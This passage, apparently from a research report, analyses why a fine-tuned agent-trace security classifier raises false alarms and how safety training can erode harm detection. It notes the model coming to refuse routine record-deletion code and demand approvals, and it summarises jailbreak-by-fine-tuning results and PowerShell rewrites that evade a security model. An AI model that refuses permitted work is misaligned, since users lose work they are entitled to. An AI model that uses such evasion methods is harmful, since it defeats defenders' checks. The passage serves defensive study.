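Del Rosario blames the training data, estimating that 90% of it focused on attacks. On this account, training gave the model a high prior probability of an attack, before any evidence from the trace. Bayes' theorem shows how much such a prior could affect the model's classifications.

Let $M$ mean that a trace is malicious, $B$ that it is benign, and $x$ what the trace contains. The theorem gives

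$$P(M \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(x)}, \qquad P(B \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(x)}.$$

Dividing one equation by the other removes $P(x)$:

$$\frac{P(M \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid M)}{P(x \mid B)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(B)}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of an attack after reading the trace. It equals the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The likelihood ratio, $P(x \mid M)/P(x \mid B)$, measures how much more common such a trace is among attacks than among ordinary workflows. The prior odds, $P(M)/P(B)$, come from the base rate.

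If 90% of cases are attacks, the prior odds of an attack are 9 to 1. A trace with neutral evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its posterior odds are also 9 to 1, a 90% probability of an attack. If only 1% of cases are attacks, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the same trace has a 1% probability of being an attack.

| Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack at a 90% base rate | Probability of attack at a 1% base rate |
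|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1/5 | 64% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 99 | 99.9% | 50% |

A model with the 90% expectation would lean towards "malicious" even for a trace five times as common among ordinary workflows as among attacks.

Ordinary training can create this expectation, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. If the model can't tell a group of traces apart, and 90% of them are labelled "malicious", it learns to give that label a probability of 0.9.

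The sampling temperature would then exaggerate the model's lean toward "malicious". Del Rosario ran the trace test at a temperature of 0.1, which raises the odds between two possible next tokens to the tenth power. Odds of 9 to 1 become about 3.5 billion to 1, so a model that gave "malicious" a 90% probability would produce that answer practically every time.

A base rate of 1% is realistic for some security work. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) estimates that the main public collection of Python software holds about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one. Attacks can be far rarer in system logs. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a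 detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

If 1% of traces were attacks, 10,000 traces would contain 100 attacks. At the rates measured on the 30 test traces, the agent-trace model would flag 60 of those attacks and 6,600 of the 9,900 ordinary workflows, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. The published precision is much higher, at 47.4%, because half the test traces were attacks.

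A test set made up mostly of attacks could have hidden the problem. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) gives an example with 11 malicious prompts for every harmless one, where a scanner that flags everything has an F1 score of 95.6%.

### Whether the attack-heavy data explain the errors

Some evidence suggests that models absorb the mix of labels in their training data. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on one classification task can shift how often a model gives each answer on another, even in a different domain. When the researchers raised the share of negative labels in one training set from about 20% to 50%, the effect varied with the task they tested.

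A shifted expectation would be easy to correct if it were the only problem. The standard method, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), is to multiply each class's probability by its new share, divide by its old share, and rescale. If the share of attacks fell from 90% to 1%, this would divide the odds of an attack by 891. The correction assumes that only the class shares have changed, as *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) makes explicit. Malicious and benign traces must each look the same in use as they did in training.

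Dividing every trace's odds by the same number does not change how the traces rank. An expectation of attack therefore acts like a lower threshold, which raises both recall and the false positive rate. As Axelsson explains, a detector whose false positive rate exceeded its recall would work better with its decisions reversed. A useful detector that flags two-thirds of benign traces should flag considerably more than two-thirds of malicious ones. For example, if scores in each class followed bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.86, recall would be about 97% at a false positive rate of 67%.

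The agent-trace model flagged 60% of malicious traces and 67% of benign ones. Across all 225 pairs of one malicious and one benign trace, the malicious trace got the more severe label in 45, the benign trace did in 60, and the other 120 were ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The labels are coarse and the sample is small, so the true recall could still exceed the false positive rate by around 25 points. But a shifted threshold alone doesn't explain the result, because it would have left the model able to rank attacks above ordinary work.

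The 90% estimate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own list of sources.

| Type of data | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic agent traces | 35,026 | 43% |
| Helpfulness and answer quality | 14,928 | 18% |
| Security fundamentals | 10,796 | 13% |
| Safety alignment | 8,913 | 11% |
| Vulnerabilities, safety evaluations and harmful queries | 4,587 | 6% |
| Factual accuracy | 4,131 | 5% |
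| Other synthetic agent scenarios | 1,709 | 2% |
| Prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmful agent tasks | 761 | 1% |

Helpfulness and factual accuracy make up about 24% of the examples. Even if everything else concerned attacks, the share would be 76%.

The share of attacks among traces probably matters most, because the model learns very little from a general question about history about how often an agent's database query is part of an attack. Del Rosario says the synthetic traces covered coordinated attacks, stealthy privilege escalation and regulatory violations, and that benign workflows were underrepresented, but gives no count. Attacks may have made up well over 90% of traces.

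Having almost no benign traces in the training data would also explain why the model could not rank them. A model that learns to call anything in the format of a trace malicious gets almost every training trace right. Further training then does little to teach it how an attack differs from a routine backup, as with the detector that relied on links in phishing emails. Del Rosario similarly suggests that the model came to treat any sequence of several steps as a threat. Moving the threshold would not fix such a model. It would need benign traces to learn from, and the proposed retraining on 80,000 benign and 80,000 malicious traces would provide them.

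Surface cues may also have contributed. The ordinary reporting workflow that the model called data exfiltration starts with a database query and ends with an email, much like an attack that queries a database and uploads the result. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found a related problem in models trained to resist prompt injection. Models with the SecAlign defence rejected 3.3% to 6.7% of harmless texts that used words such as "override" in ordinary contexts, but 45% to 65% when the texts were also about security.

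The last 141 examples are another possible cause. After the first round, when asked for code to delete database records older than 30 days, the model wrote it. After the third, it declined and asked for human approval, backups and an audit log. Del Rosario counts this as an improvement, but the change also suggests that the later rounds made the model more wary of routine work. Without trace scores after each round, there is no way to tell which round produced the false alarms.

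### The missing score for the starting model

Del Rosario reports no trace scores for the starting model either, so that model may already have raised the false alarms. Another team's results make this a serious possibility. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, the general model behind Cisco's security model, scored only 18.0% on classifying security alerts before any fine-tuning.

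General models can also over-flag ordinary activity without attack-heavy training. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tested language models on transactions from a money-laundering dataset, with a few examples in the prompt. False positives made up 38.7% to 63.6% of all cases, depending on the model. GPT-OSS-120B classified 85% of illicit transactions correctly but misclassified 87% of ordinary ones. That closely resembles the agent-trace result, even though nobody had fine-tuned the model to find money laundering.

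### The prompt that changed nothing

Del Rosario tried to correct the false alarms with a longer prompt. It instructed the model to report an attack only on clear evidence and stated that most business workflows are benign. It also listed signs of benign and malicious activity, with a worked example of each. The published totals for the same 30 traces did not change. The model still flagged 9 of the 15 malicious traces. It also flagged 10 of the 15 benign traces and called none of them benign.

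The worked examples closely resembled two of the traces that the model had misjudged. In the benign example, an agent queries a database, produces a PDF and emails it to a manager, which is the same sequence as the reporting workflow that the model had called data exfiltration. In the malicious example, an agent reads the file of user accounts and sends data to an attacker's server, much like the trace that the model had rated only suspicious. Copying the verdicts from the examples would have improved both totals. The model either didn't use the examples or did better on these traces and worse on others, and the published totals don't show which.

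Each example also stated the correct verdict in the user's message, before the sample reply, while the test traces came without a verdict. A model could therefore learn from the examples to repeat a verdict rather than judge a trace. The prompt didn't explain when to use "suspicious", either.

Del Rosario concludes that the result "definitively rules out prompt-based solutions", which is too strong a claim to base on one prompt and 30 traces. It is also hard to reconcile with one of the proposed remedies, a system that would look up examples of benign workflows and give them to the model as context, which is another way of putting examples in the prompt.

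Other research suggests that fine-tuning can weaken a model's use of examples in its prompt without eliminating it. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (He and Hu, 2026) tested Llama 2 7B on classification tasks with arbitrary labels that it could learn only from the prompt. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy was 30.6 points higher with correct examples than with the labels swapped. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the gap was 18.8 points. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) shows, in a theoretical analysis of simplified models, that training all the attention weights can damage the ability to learn from examples, while training only the value matrices preserves it. Del Rosario applied LoRA to all four types of attention matrix and to other layers.

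Two examples may have been too few to change the model's answers. *Beyond Performance* (2024) tested models on 197 two-class tasks with eight examples in each prompt, and found that the mix of labels had little effect on most tasks unless one label heavily outnumbered the other. By that result, one benign and one malicious example should have had little effect on the model's answers, even if training had not made them hard to change.

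### How far the case supports lock-in

Research on synthetic data uses a term similar to "lock-in". In *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026) prompted two models with about 7 billion parameters to generate credit card records. Even with up to ten real records in the prompt, the models kept producing a small set of common occupations that barely overlapped with the 494 in the real data. None of the generated transactions were fraudulent, compared with 0.58% of the real ones. After LoRA training, one model's occupations matched the real data much more closely, and both models generated a few fraudulent transactions.

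That experiment overstates how rigid the models were, because ten records can't convey the frequencies of 494 occupations. For features with fewer categories, examples had mixed effects. In one model, the mismatch for US states, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.73 without examples to 0.38 with ten, but the mismatch for gender rose from 0.13 to 0.44. Pelusi and colleagues also studied expectations that came from pretraining and that LoRA training could change, whereas in the agent-trace model, LoRA training is the suspected source of the expectation.

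The agent-trace case meets part of the definition of lock-in. The model kept making an error that the prompt directly addressed, and it erred towards the label that was probably most common in its training traces. But if the starting model would have made the same mistakes under the same prompt, the new training did not cause them. The case also concerns instruction tuning, so it bears on the claim's third and fourth links but provides no evidence about continued pretraining on raw security text.

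The claim predicts missed harms, but this model raised false alarms. The odds formula shows how the same training could produce both. Suppose nearly all the traces in a training set are attacks, while only 2% of its ordinary conversations are harmful. A romance scam whose wording is ten times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones would then have posterior odds of 10 × 2/98, or a 17% probability of being harmful. The model would label the scam harmless and a disk check an attack. Del Rosario did not test the model on conversations, so nobody knows whether it behaves this way.

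## Whether the model loses its knowledge of harm or stops using it

A model that calls a romance scam harmless could be failing for any of three reasons. Training may have erased the information that separates scams from ordinary messages, so that the model's activations no longer differ between them. The information may survive but no longer influence the answer. Or the model may still classify the message correctly but answer in a form that the test doesn't count, such as a paragraph about the sender's motives when the scorer searches for the word "harmful".

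An invented model with two activations shows the difference. The activation $h_1$ is 1 for a deceptive message and 0 for an honest one, while $h_2$ is 1 for a technical message and 0 for any other. The model answers "harmful" if

$$2h_1 + h_2 > 1.$$

A romance scam is deceptive but not technical ($h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0$), so it scores 2 and the model flags it. If training erases the information about deception, $h_1$ becomes 0 for every message and the scam scores 0. If training instead changes the scoring rule to $2h_2$, the scam also scores 0, but $h_1$ is still 1 and remains visible in the activations. Phishing emails are both deceptive and technical, so they score 2 under the new rule and recall on phishing does not change. A test that included honest technical messages would show a change, because the model now flags those too. If only the format has changed, the scam still scores 2, but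 the model no longer gives its verdict in the expected words.

The remedy also depends on the cause. If the model has lost the ability to detect harm, a developer has to teach it again. If the model still has the ability but doesn't use it, a few examples may get the model to use it again. If the problem is the format of its answers, a different scoring rule may be enough.

### Three tests and how they mislead

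Format problems are easier to check for than the other explanations. A researcher can read the full answers or compare the probabilities that the model gives to "harmful" and "harmless" as the next token. The table shows the expected result of each test in the simplest cases.

| Test | Information erased | Information unused | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | Near chance | Accurate | Accurate |
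| A few examples in the prompt | Little help | May help | Usually help |
| Brief retraining on old examples | As slow as in a model that never had the ability | Fast | Fast |

To use a probe, a researcher records the model's activations on several hundred scams and harmless messages, trains a simple classifier on them, and tests it on other messages. The test messages must be new because a linear probe with 4,096 inputs can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples, including a random one.

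Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. In the invented model, a probe could read $h_1$ perfectly after the scoring rule had stopped using it. The probe may also be detecting something simpler than harm, such as the words "hospital" and "transfer". If a classifier that only counts words does equally well, the probe reveals little about the model. A failed probe doesn't prove erasure either, because the information may lie in another layer, at another token, or in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

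Using examples in the prompt to test whether the model kept its knowledge can mislead, because the examples may teach it something new. If five romance scams in the prompt restore recall on romance scams, the model may have remembered how to detect them or learned from the five. If recall stays low, the model may still have the knowledge, since He and Hu found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's use of examples.

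This weakness is worse for brief retraining. To tell whether fast relearning reflects knowledge the model kept, its speed has to be compared with that of a control model that never had the ability and receives the same examples.

### Spurious forgetting

The best-known relearning results are in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, by Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama 2 7B Chat for ten passes on ten examples that present the assistant as absolutely obedient. Its safety score, the share of harmful test requests that failed to jailbreak it, fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and the score rose to about 99%.

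Ten refusals are far too few to teach a model the whole range of harmful requests, so most of the knowledge it needed must have survived, unless the model simply learned to refuse everything. Ten refusals might be enough to teach that, and it would also produce a high score. To rule it out, the test also has to count refusals of harmless requests.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the knowledge survived. Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 of them, then on questions and answers about the same people. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates.

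To test whether the model had kept the old facts, they retrained copies of it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Copies taken during those 150 updates scored nearly 100%, and copies from the end of training scored 96%. One invented person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so the retraining could not have taught the model the test answers, and the facts must still have been stored in it. The old and new tasks both used questions and answers, so a change of format is not an obvious explanation. The result best fits the view that the model kept the information but stopped using it.

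Unlike birthdays, scams resemble one another, so training a model on half of a set of scams would help it detect the other half even if it could not detect scams before. A good score after retraining would therefore be weaker evidence of retained knowledge for scams than for birthdays.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a mechanism for this kind of forgetting. In their simplified model, each fact $i$ has a key $k_i$, a vector that stands for the question, and all keys share a common part of strength $\alpha$. Training on $n$ new facts moves the internal state $h_a$ of an old fact at the rate

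$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\delta_b$ is the slope of the loss on new fact $b$ with respect to its internal state, and $\bar\delta$ is the average slope. The approximation works because the parts of the keys that are specific to each fact are nearly perpendicular, which leaves only the common part. The result is the same for every old fact, so they all move together. If the new answers come from one region of the vocabulary, they all move towards it.

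Suppose the right answer to an old question scores 5, the other old answers score 3, and the best new answer scores 2. If a common shift adds 4 to the score of every new answer, the best new answer scores 6 and the model gives that instead of the right one. But the right answer still scores higher than the other old answers, so subtracting the shift makes the model give it again.

Palit and colleagues found much the same in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. When they trained it on new facts, it stopped recalling old ones while it had still learned almost none of the new ones. Removing the strongest direction from every weight update restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did not. The remaining losses grew slowly and were specific to each fact, which looks more like erasure.

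Without this intervention, recall of the old facts recovered as training continued on the new facts alone if those were random details about invented people, but it never recovered if they were about real products. Palit and colleagues attribute the lack of recovery to products giving clues to their manufacturers, which keeps the common shift useful to the model.

Security labels are more like the products, because a message's content usually gives clues to its label. By analogy, a shift towards security answers could persist as long as security training continues. This is speculative, because the experiment used one small model and tested facts rather than judgements about harm.

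### Why refusals are weak evidence

A model usually has to recognise a harmful request and then decline it. If $D$ is the share of harmful requests it recognises and $W$ the share of those it declines, the refusal rate is roughly

$$R = D \times W.$$

Suppose $W$ and $D$ both start at 0.95, so the model refuses 90% of harmful requests. If either one falls to 0.21 while the other stays at 0.95, the refusal rate drops to 20%. The refusal rate alone can't show which one changed, and the same is true of the fall in safety after training on CyberLLMInstruct.

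A model's refusal rate can fall without any training. When Zhao and colleagues left out the formatting tokens that normally follow the user's request, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, and Qwen2's from 98.0% to 81.3%. The weights were the same in both conditions, so forgetting can't explain the difference.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked an internal measure of harmfulness while they trained models to comply. For a request with activation $h^l$ at layer $l$, taken at the last token of the request, the measure is

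$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}})\right],$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and the two $\mu^l$ are the average activations for known harmful and harmless requests. A positive value means that the request looks more like the harmful ones. After training on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, the models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training set. The average $\Delta$ for such requests barely changed.

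This directly supports the view that the model retains the information but does not use it, at least when deciding whether to refuse. However, 400 examples are very few compared with CyberLLMInstruct or a full security corpus, and longer training could also change the internal measure.

The measure also makes mistakes. Zhao and colleagues used it as a detector on harmful requests that the original models had accepted, counting any positive $\Delta$ as a detection. It detected 93.9% of these requests in Llama 2 but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. A better threshold than zero might detect more of them. Still, models probably accept some harmful requests because they don't recognize the harm, so a fall in refusals is a good reason to test detection separately.

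### No separate place for safety

Other experiments seem to conflict with the idea of a distinct harmfulness signal. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a subspace (a set of directions) specific to safety in the weights and activations of five Llama and Qwen models, but did not find one.

The researchers measured how the weights changed when each base model was turned into a chat model, and found the main directions of that change. They then trained the chat models further on either mathematics or harmful answers, keeping only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions. Compared with keeping the part along random directions, this made the models better at mathematics after the mathematics training and more harmful after the training on harmful answers. When the researchers trained on a mixture of the two and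 removed the part along the main directions, harmfulness and mathematical skill both fell.

For the activations, they compared mathematics problems with two collections of harmful prompts, using 5,000 prompts from each. If the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are the main directions of two sets of activations, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ directions each, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}.$$

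The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one set lies entirely within the other. The two harmful collections did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems.

This is compatible with what Zhao and colleagues found, because two groups can vary in the same directions and still be easy to separate. Suppose every activation is a point on a plane. Harmful prompts are spread from −10 to 10 along the horizontal axis at a height of 1. Harmless prompts are spread over the same range at a height of −1. Both groups have almost the same main direction, so their overlap is close to 1, but a horizontal line at height 0 separates them perfectly.

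Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is not linearly separable in language models, but their overlap measure doesn't test this, as a probe would. They also recorded activations at the last generated token, while Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness represented most clearly at the end of the user's request.

The study doesn't favour any of the three explanations, but its results on weights make collateral damage more plausible, because ordinary learning and safety seem to depend on many of the same directions. Security training could therefore disturb either the information about harm or the model's use of it.

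### Guard models trained on harmless instructions

Guard models are more relevant to this question because they are built to detect harm. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They made three passes over the data.

They measured how well the activations separated harmful from harmless prompts before and after training. Their Fisher score is the distance between the two class averages divided by the sum of the spreads within each class:

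$$\frac{\lVert \mu_h - \mu_b \rVert}{\sigma_h + \sigma_b}.$$

To measure behaviour, they gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched the replies for keywords that indicated refusal or compliance. The table shows the results before and after training.

| | Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | LlamaGuard-3-8B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between class averages | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
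| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| Refused | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Complied | 0% → 0% | 5% → 10% | 0% → 5% |
| Neither | 15% → 100% | 90% → 75% | 65% → 90% |

Hossain and colleagues say their experimental results are complete only for Granite Guardian. They report the table's measures for all three models and a further test of attacks only for WildGuard.

None of this measures detection directly. A guard model is meant to label prompts safe or unsafe, so a correct label can be scored as neither refusal nor compliance. For the untrained LlamaGuard, 18 of 20 replies were scored that way, which probably reflects the scoring method more than the guard's ability. The behavioural test also included no harmless prompts, so it can't provide a false positive rate.

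A numerical fault may explain why Granite Guardian appears to be a case of erasure. A distance of exactly 0.00 between the averages is hard to explain unless the model's activations were the same for every prompt, in which case it lost much more than its knowledge of harm. A fault that set all the activations to zero would also produce the zeros in the table. Fewer than 200 weight updates on ordinary instructions would be unlikely to make the activations identical without some fault of this kind.

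WildGuard's result better fits a model that keeps its knowledge of harm but stops using it. Its class averages moved closer together, but the spread within each class shrank by about as much, so the Fisher score hardly changed. Refusals still fell from 7 to 1 out of 20, and in the further test, the success rate of attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. Its output format may also have changed, because Alpaca teaches a model to answer requests, and WildGuard may have started answering prompts that it should have labelled.

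The samples in each category are too small to show where attack success rose most. It rose from 10% to 40% for malware and hacking and fell from 10% to 0% for fraud, but the percentages suggest that each of these categories had only about ten prompts.

LlamaGuard's Fisher score fell and its refusals rose slightly, the opposite of WildGuard's changes. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the separation of activations predicts safety behaviour better than how far the activations have moved. Yet in two of their three models, the Fisher score and the refusal rate changed in opposite directions, so a developer who monitored only the Fisher score would have missed WildGuard's decline.

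### A security model and the commands it missed

In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (June 2026), Fetterman traced a detection failure inside a real security model, Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, and compared the model with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both models had to classify scripts written in PowerShell, a command language used mainly on Windows, as malicious or benign.

Fetterman used 293 pairs of scripts, one malicious and one benign, that shared the same suspicious terms, so the presence of a term couldn't determine the answer. Fetterman then replaced the activations of selected components in Foundation-Sec to find which ones its verdicts depended on. Doing this to four attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier in the text) cut the average margin in favour of "malicious" from 4.71 to 0.89 and changed the verdict in 87 of the 293 pairs.

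Llama relied on the same layer but spread the detection over more heads. Fetterman concludes that security training adjusted a detector Foundation-Sec had inherited rather than building a new one. The adjustment helped on a smaller set of ordinary scripts, where Foundation-Sec classified 100% correctly and Llama 95.3%, mainly because Foundation-Sec raised fewer false alarms.

Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts so that some commands looked different but did the same thing. The rewrites came in three sets.

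| Set of rewritten scripts | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Direct substitutions | 6 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Commands assembled as the script runs | 4 of 46 | 0 of 46 |
| Changes of letter case | 9 of 63 | 0 of 63 |

Every rewrite started from a script that Foundation-Sec had classified correctly. Sixteen of its 19 misses came from four types of rewrite. Each type had four scripts, and the model missed all of them. Because the misses were concentrated in so few types, the 12% miss rate is not an estimate of how often the model would miss rewritten attacks in practice.

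In the misses that Fetterman traced in detail, the attention heads still responded to the malicious content. Other computations, spread over the first 13 layers, then reversed its effect, so that evidence of an attack pushed the answer towards "benign". In the invented model at the start of this section, this would be like giving $h_1$ a negative weight. Neither erasure nor a format problem fits this result. It is the clearest case discussed here of a security model that has the relevant information but fails to use it properly.

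The study also shows that what a probe can read in the original model can be a poor guide to what the security model uses for a particular script. Fetterman trained linear probes on Llama's activations to predict how much each of the four heads contributed to the evidence of malice. The predictions correlated with the measured contributions at 0.80 to 0.87, but the correlation was only 0.41 when he used the same probes to predict how much Foundation-Sec's verdicts depended on those heads.

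Prompting the model to judge a script by its overall purpose fixed all four misses of one type, but it raised the number of misses from 5 to 12 on 43 of the scripts with changed letter case. Llama missed none of the rewritten scripts with either the original or the new prompt.

Meta made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by adding its own chat training to the same base model that Cisco started from, so comparing it with Cisco's model is not strictly a before-and-after comparison. The difference between the two could come from Cisco's continued pretraining, from Cisco's instruction tuning, or partly from Meta's chat training.

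All the scripts were also security material, so the model failed on unfamiliar forms of a harm within its own field, as with the held-out web attacks. Fetterman did not test whether Foundation-Sec would likewise retain evidence of a romance scam internally.

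## Methods that preserve detection during security training

A developer can intervene at several links in the chain to help a security model keep recognising romance scams. The table lists the main methods, the link each one acts on, and the training data used in the experiments described below.

| Method | What the developer adds | Link it acts on | Data in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old or general text | 2: damage to general knowledge of harm | Security text |
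| Stored scores | Old examples with the original model's scores | 2 | Mathematics, film reviews, code |
| Weight penalties | A cost for changing important weights | 1: movement of the weights | Mathematics, film reviews, code |
| Chosen safety examples | A few refusals or labelled harms | 3: instruction tuning restores only what it contains | Seven general tasks |
| Weight merging | A share of the original weights | 1 | Security text, mathematics, film reviews, code |
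| Separate detector | A second model | None, since it bypasses the chain | Jailbreaks and general safety data |

These methods aim to limit the loss of detection during training, so that less has to be restored by prompting. None of them acts directly on the fourth link, the failure of prompts to restore detection.

### Replay

If replayed text makes up a share $r$ of the training data, training minimises

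$$(1-r)\,L_{\text{new}} + r\,L_{\text{old}}.$$

In the two-weight example used earlier, the old loss has its optimum at (0, 0), with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and the new loss is half the squared distance to (1, 1). Setting the slope of the mixture to zero gives the final value of a weight with old curvature $h$:

$$\theta = \frac{1-r}{(1-r) + r h}.$$

At $r = 0.3$, the steep weight stops at 0.7/3.7 = 0.19 and the flat weight at 0.7/0.73 = 0.96. The old loss ends at about 0.22 instead of 5.05, while the new loss ends at about 0.33 instead of zero.

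| Share of replay | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.05 | 0 |
| 5% | 2.20 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 1.17 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.42 |

A small amount of replay has a large effect here because even a few examples produce a strong gradient on the steep weight. Replay at 50% gives the same result as elastic weight consolidation with $\lambda = 1$. When both losses are quadratic, the two methods are equivalent, with $\lambda = r/(1-r)$. Replay needs no estimate of the curvature, but it requires the old data and more computation. At $r = 0.3$, covering the same amount of security text takes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much training.

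The calculation assumes that the replayed data exercise the ability at risk. If the loss on the replayed text instead depends mainly on the second weight, with curvatures of 0.1 for the first weight and 10 for the second, training at $r = 0.3$ ends at (0.96, 0.19). The loss on romance scams is then 4.60, not much better than without replay. General educational text, such as the 30% that RedSage's developers mixed in, will protect harm detection only to the extent that the text and harm detection depend on the same weights. Replaying labelled scams, threats and friendly messages would protect it more directly, but developers can include only the harms they think of.

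### Falling loss as evidence for replay

At least one study has tested replay directly on security text. *VectraYX-Nano* (Santillana, 2026) describes a Spanish security model with 42 million parameters, trained from scratch in three phases. The first phase used only conversation, mostly film subtitles. The second used 75% technical text, mainly about security, and 25% replayed conversation. The third used 70% material on hacking tools and exploits, 20% text from the second phase and 10% conversation.

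The losses at the end of the three phases, 3.17, 3.00 and 2.16, probably come from different data, so their steady fall may not be the "direct evidence that the replay buffer prevents catastrophic forgetting" that Santillana calls it. The published loss drops from 3.00 to 2.59 at the boundary between the second and third phases. Each phase continues from the weights of the one before, so the sudden drop most likely occurred because the third mixture was easier to predict.

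Forgetting would raise the loss on conversation, but the published figures do not report that loss separately. Conversation is only 10% of the third mixture, so even a large rise could go unnoticed in the total. The published total of 2.16 could result from an unchanged loss of 3.17 on conversation and 2.05 on the rest, or from a loss of 5.17 on conversation and 1.83 on the rest.

Santillana trained versions with 0%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% replayed conversation in the second phase, then tested whether they could hold a simple conversation. They scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, respectively. The version with no replay did almost as well as the best, so there was little measured forgetting for replay to prevent. However, every version was trained on conversation again in the third phase and then instruction-tuned before the test, and either step could have repaired earlier damage.

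The differences between the scores may also be noise. Santillana describes a test of 314 prompts, each marked pass or fail, but no whole number of passes out of 314 gives the published score of 0.900. Nine passes out of ten would give that score, and if the test used ten prompts, the gap between no replay and 25% replay is one prompt from a single training run.

Another of Santillana's tests comes closer to harm detection. The model must classify a text as phishing, ransomware, other malware, a sophisticated long-term attack or something else. A software error gave the 42-million-parameter models empty prompts, and they scored about 0.20, the same as guessing among five classes. The effect of replay on this ability is therefore unknown.

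Santillana's results on instruction tuning are better evidence for mixing data. After LoRA training on 2,801 examples of software tool calls alone, the model's score on vulnerability questions fell from about 0.23 to 0.011. When the same examples were mixed with conversations and vulnerability questions, the score was 0.332, and the model chose the right tool more often (23.0% of the time, compared with 14.5%). Both results are averages over four runs. The comparison is not exact because the mixed version did not use LoRA, but the drop in score shows that LoRA alone does not prevent this loss when the training data is very narrow.

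### Replaying the original model's scores

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods designed to prevent forgetting can preserve refusals. They first trained base models on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on mathematics problems, Python code, or film reviews labelled as positive or negative.

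The method they favour is dark experience replay (DER). Before fine-tuning, the developer runs the safety-trained model on a small set of old prompts and stores each prompt $x$ with the model's raw scores $z$ for every possible next token. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{user}}}\big[\text{CE}(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim B}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2\big].$$

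The first term is the ordinary loss on the new data $D_{\text{user}}$. The second penalises the squared difference between the model's current scores $f_\theta(x)$ and its original scores on old prompts $x$ from the stored set $B$.

Suppose the original model gave a message a 0.8 probability of being a scam. Ordinary replay with the label "scam" would push that probability towards 1. DER would pull it back towards 0.8 if it drifted in either direction, so a detection threshold chosen before training should still apply. The second term doesn't need a correct label, so a developer could also store scores for unlabelled messages, although this would preserve the original model's mistakes.

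Alssum and colleagues also tested five other methods:

- **Refresh Learning** replays old examples but makes a small "unlearning" update before each ordinary one, to stop the model from memorising them.
- **A-GEM** uses old examples only to check the direction of each update. If the new gradient is (1, −2) and the old one is (1, 1), their dot product is −1, so following the new gradient would raise the old loss. A-GEM changes the new gradient to (1.5, −1.5), which is perpendicular to the old one.
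- **Learning without Forgetting (LwF)** needs no old data. It penalises changes in the model's last hidden state on the new examples.
- **Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** penalises changes to weights that matter for the old task.
- **MagMax** merges weights after training.

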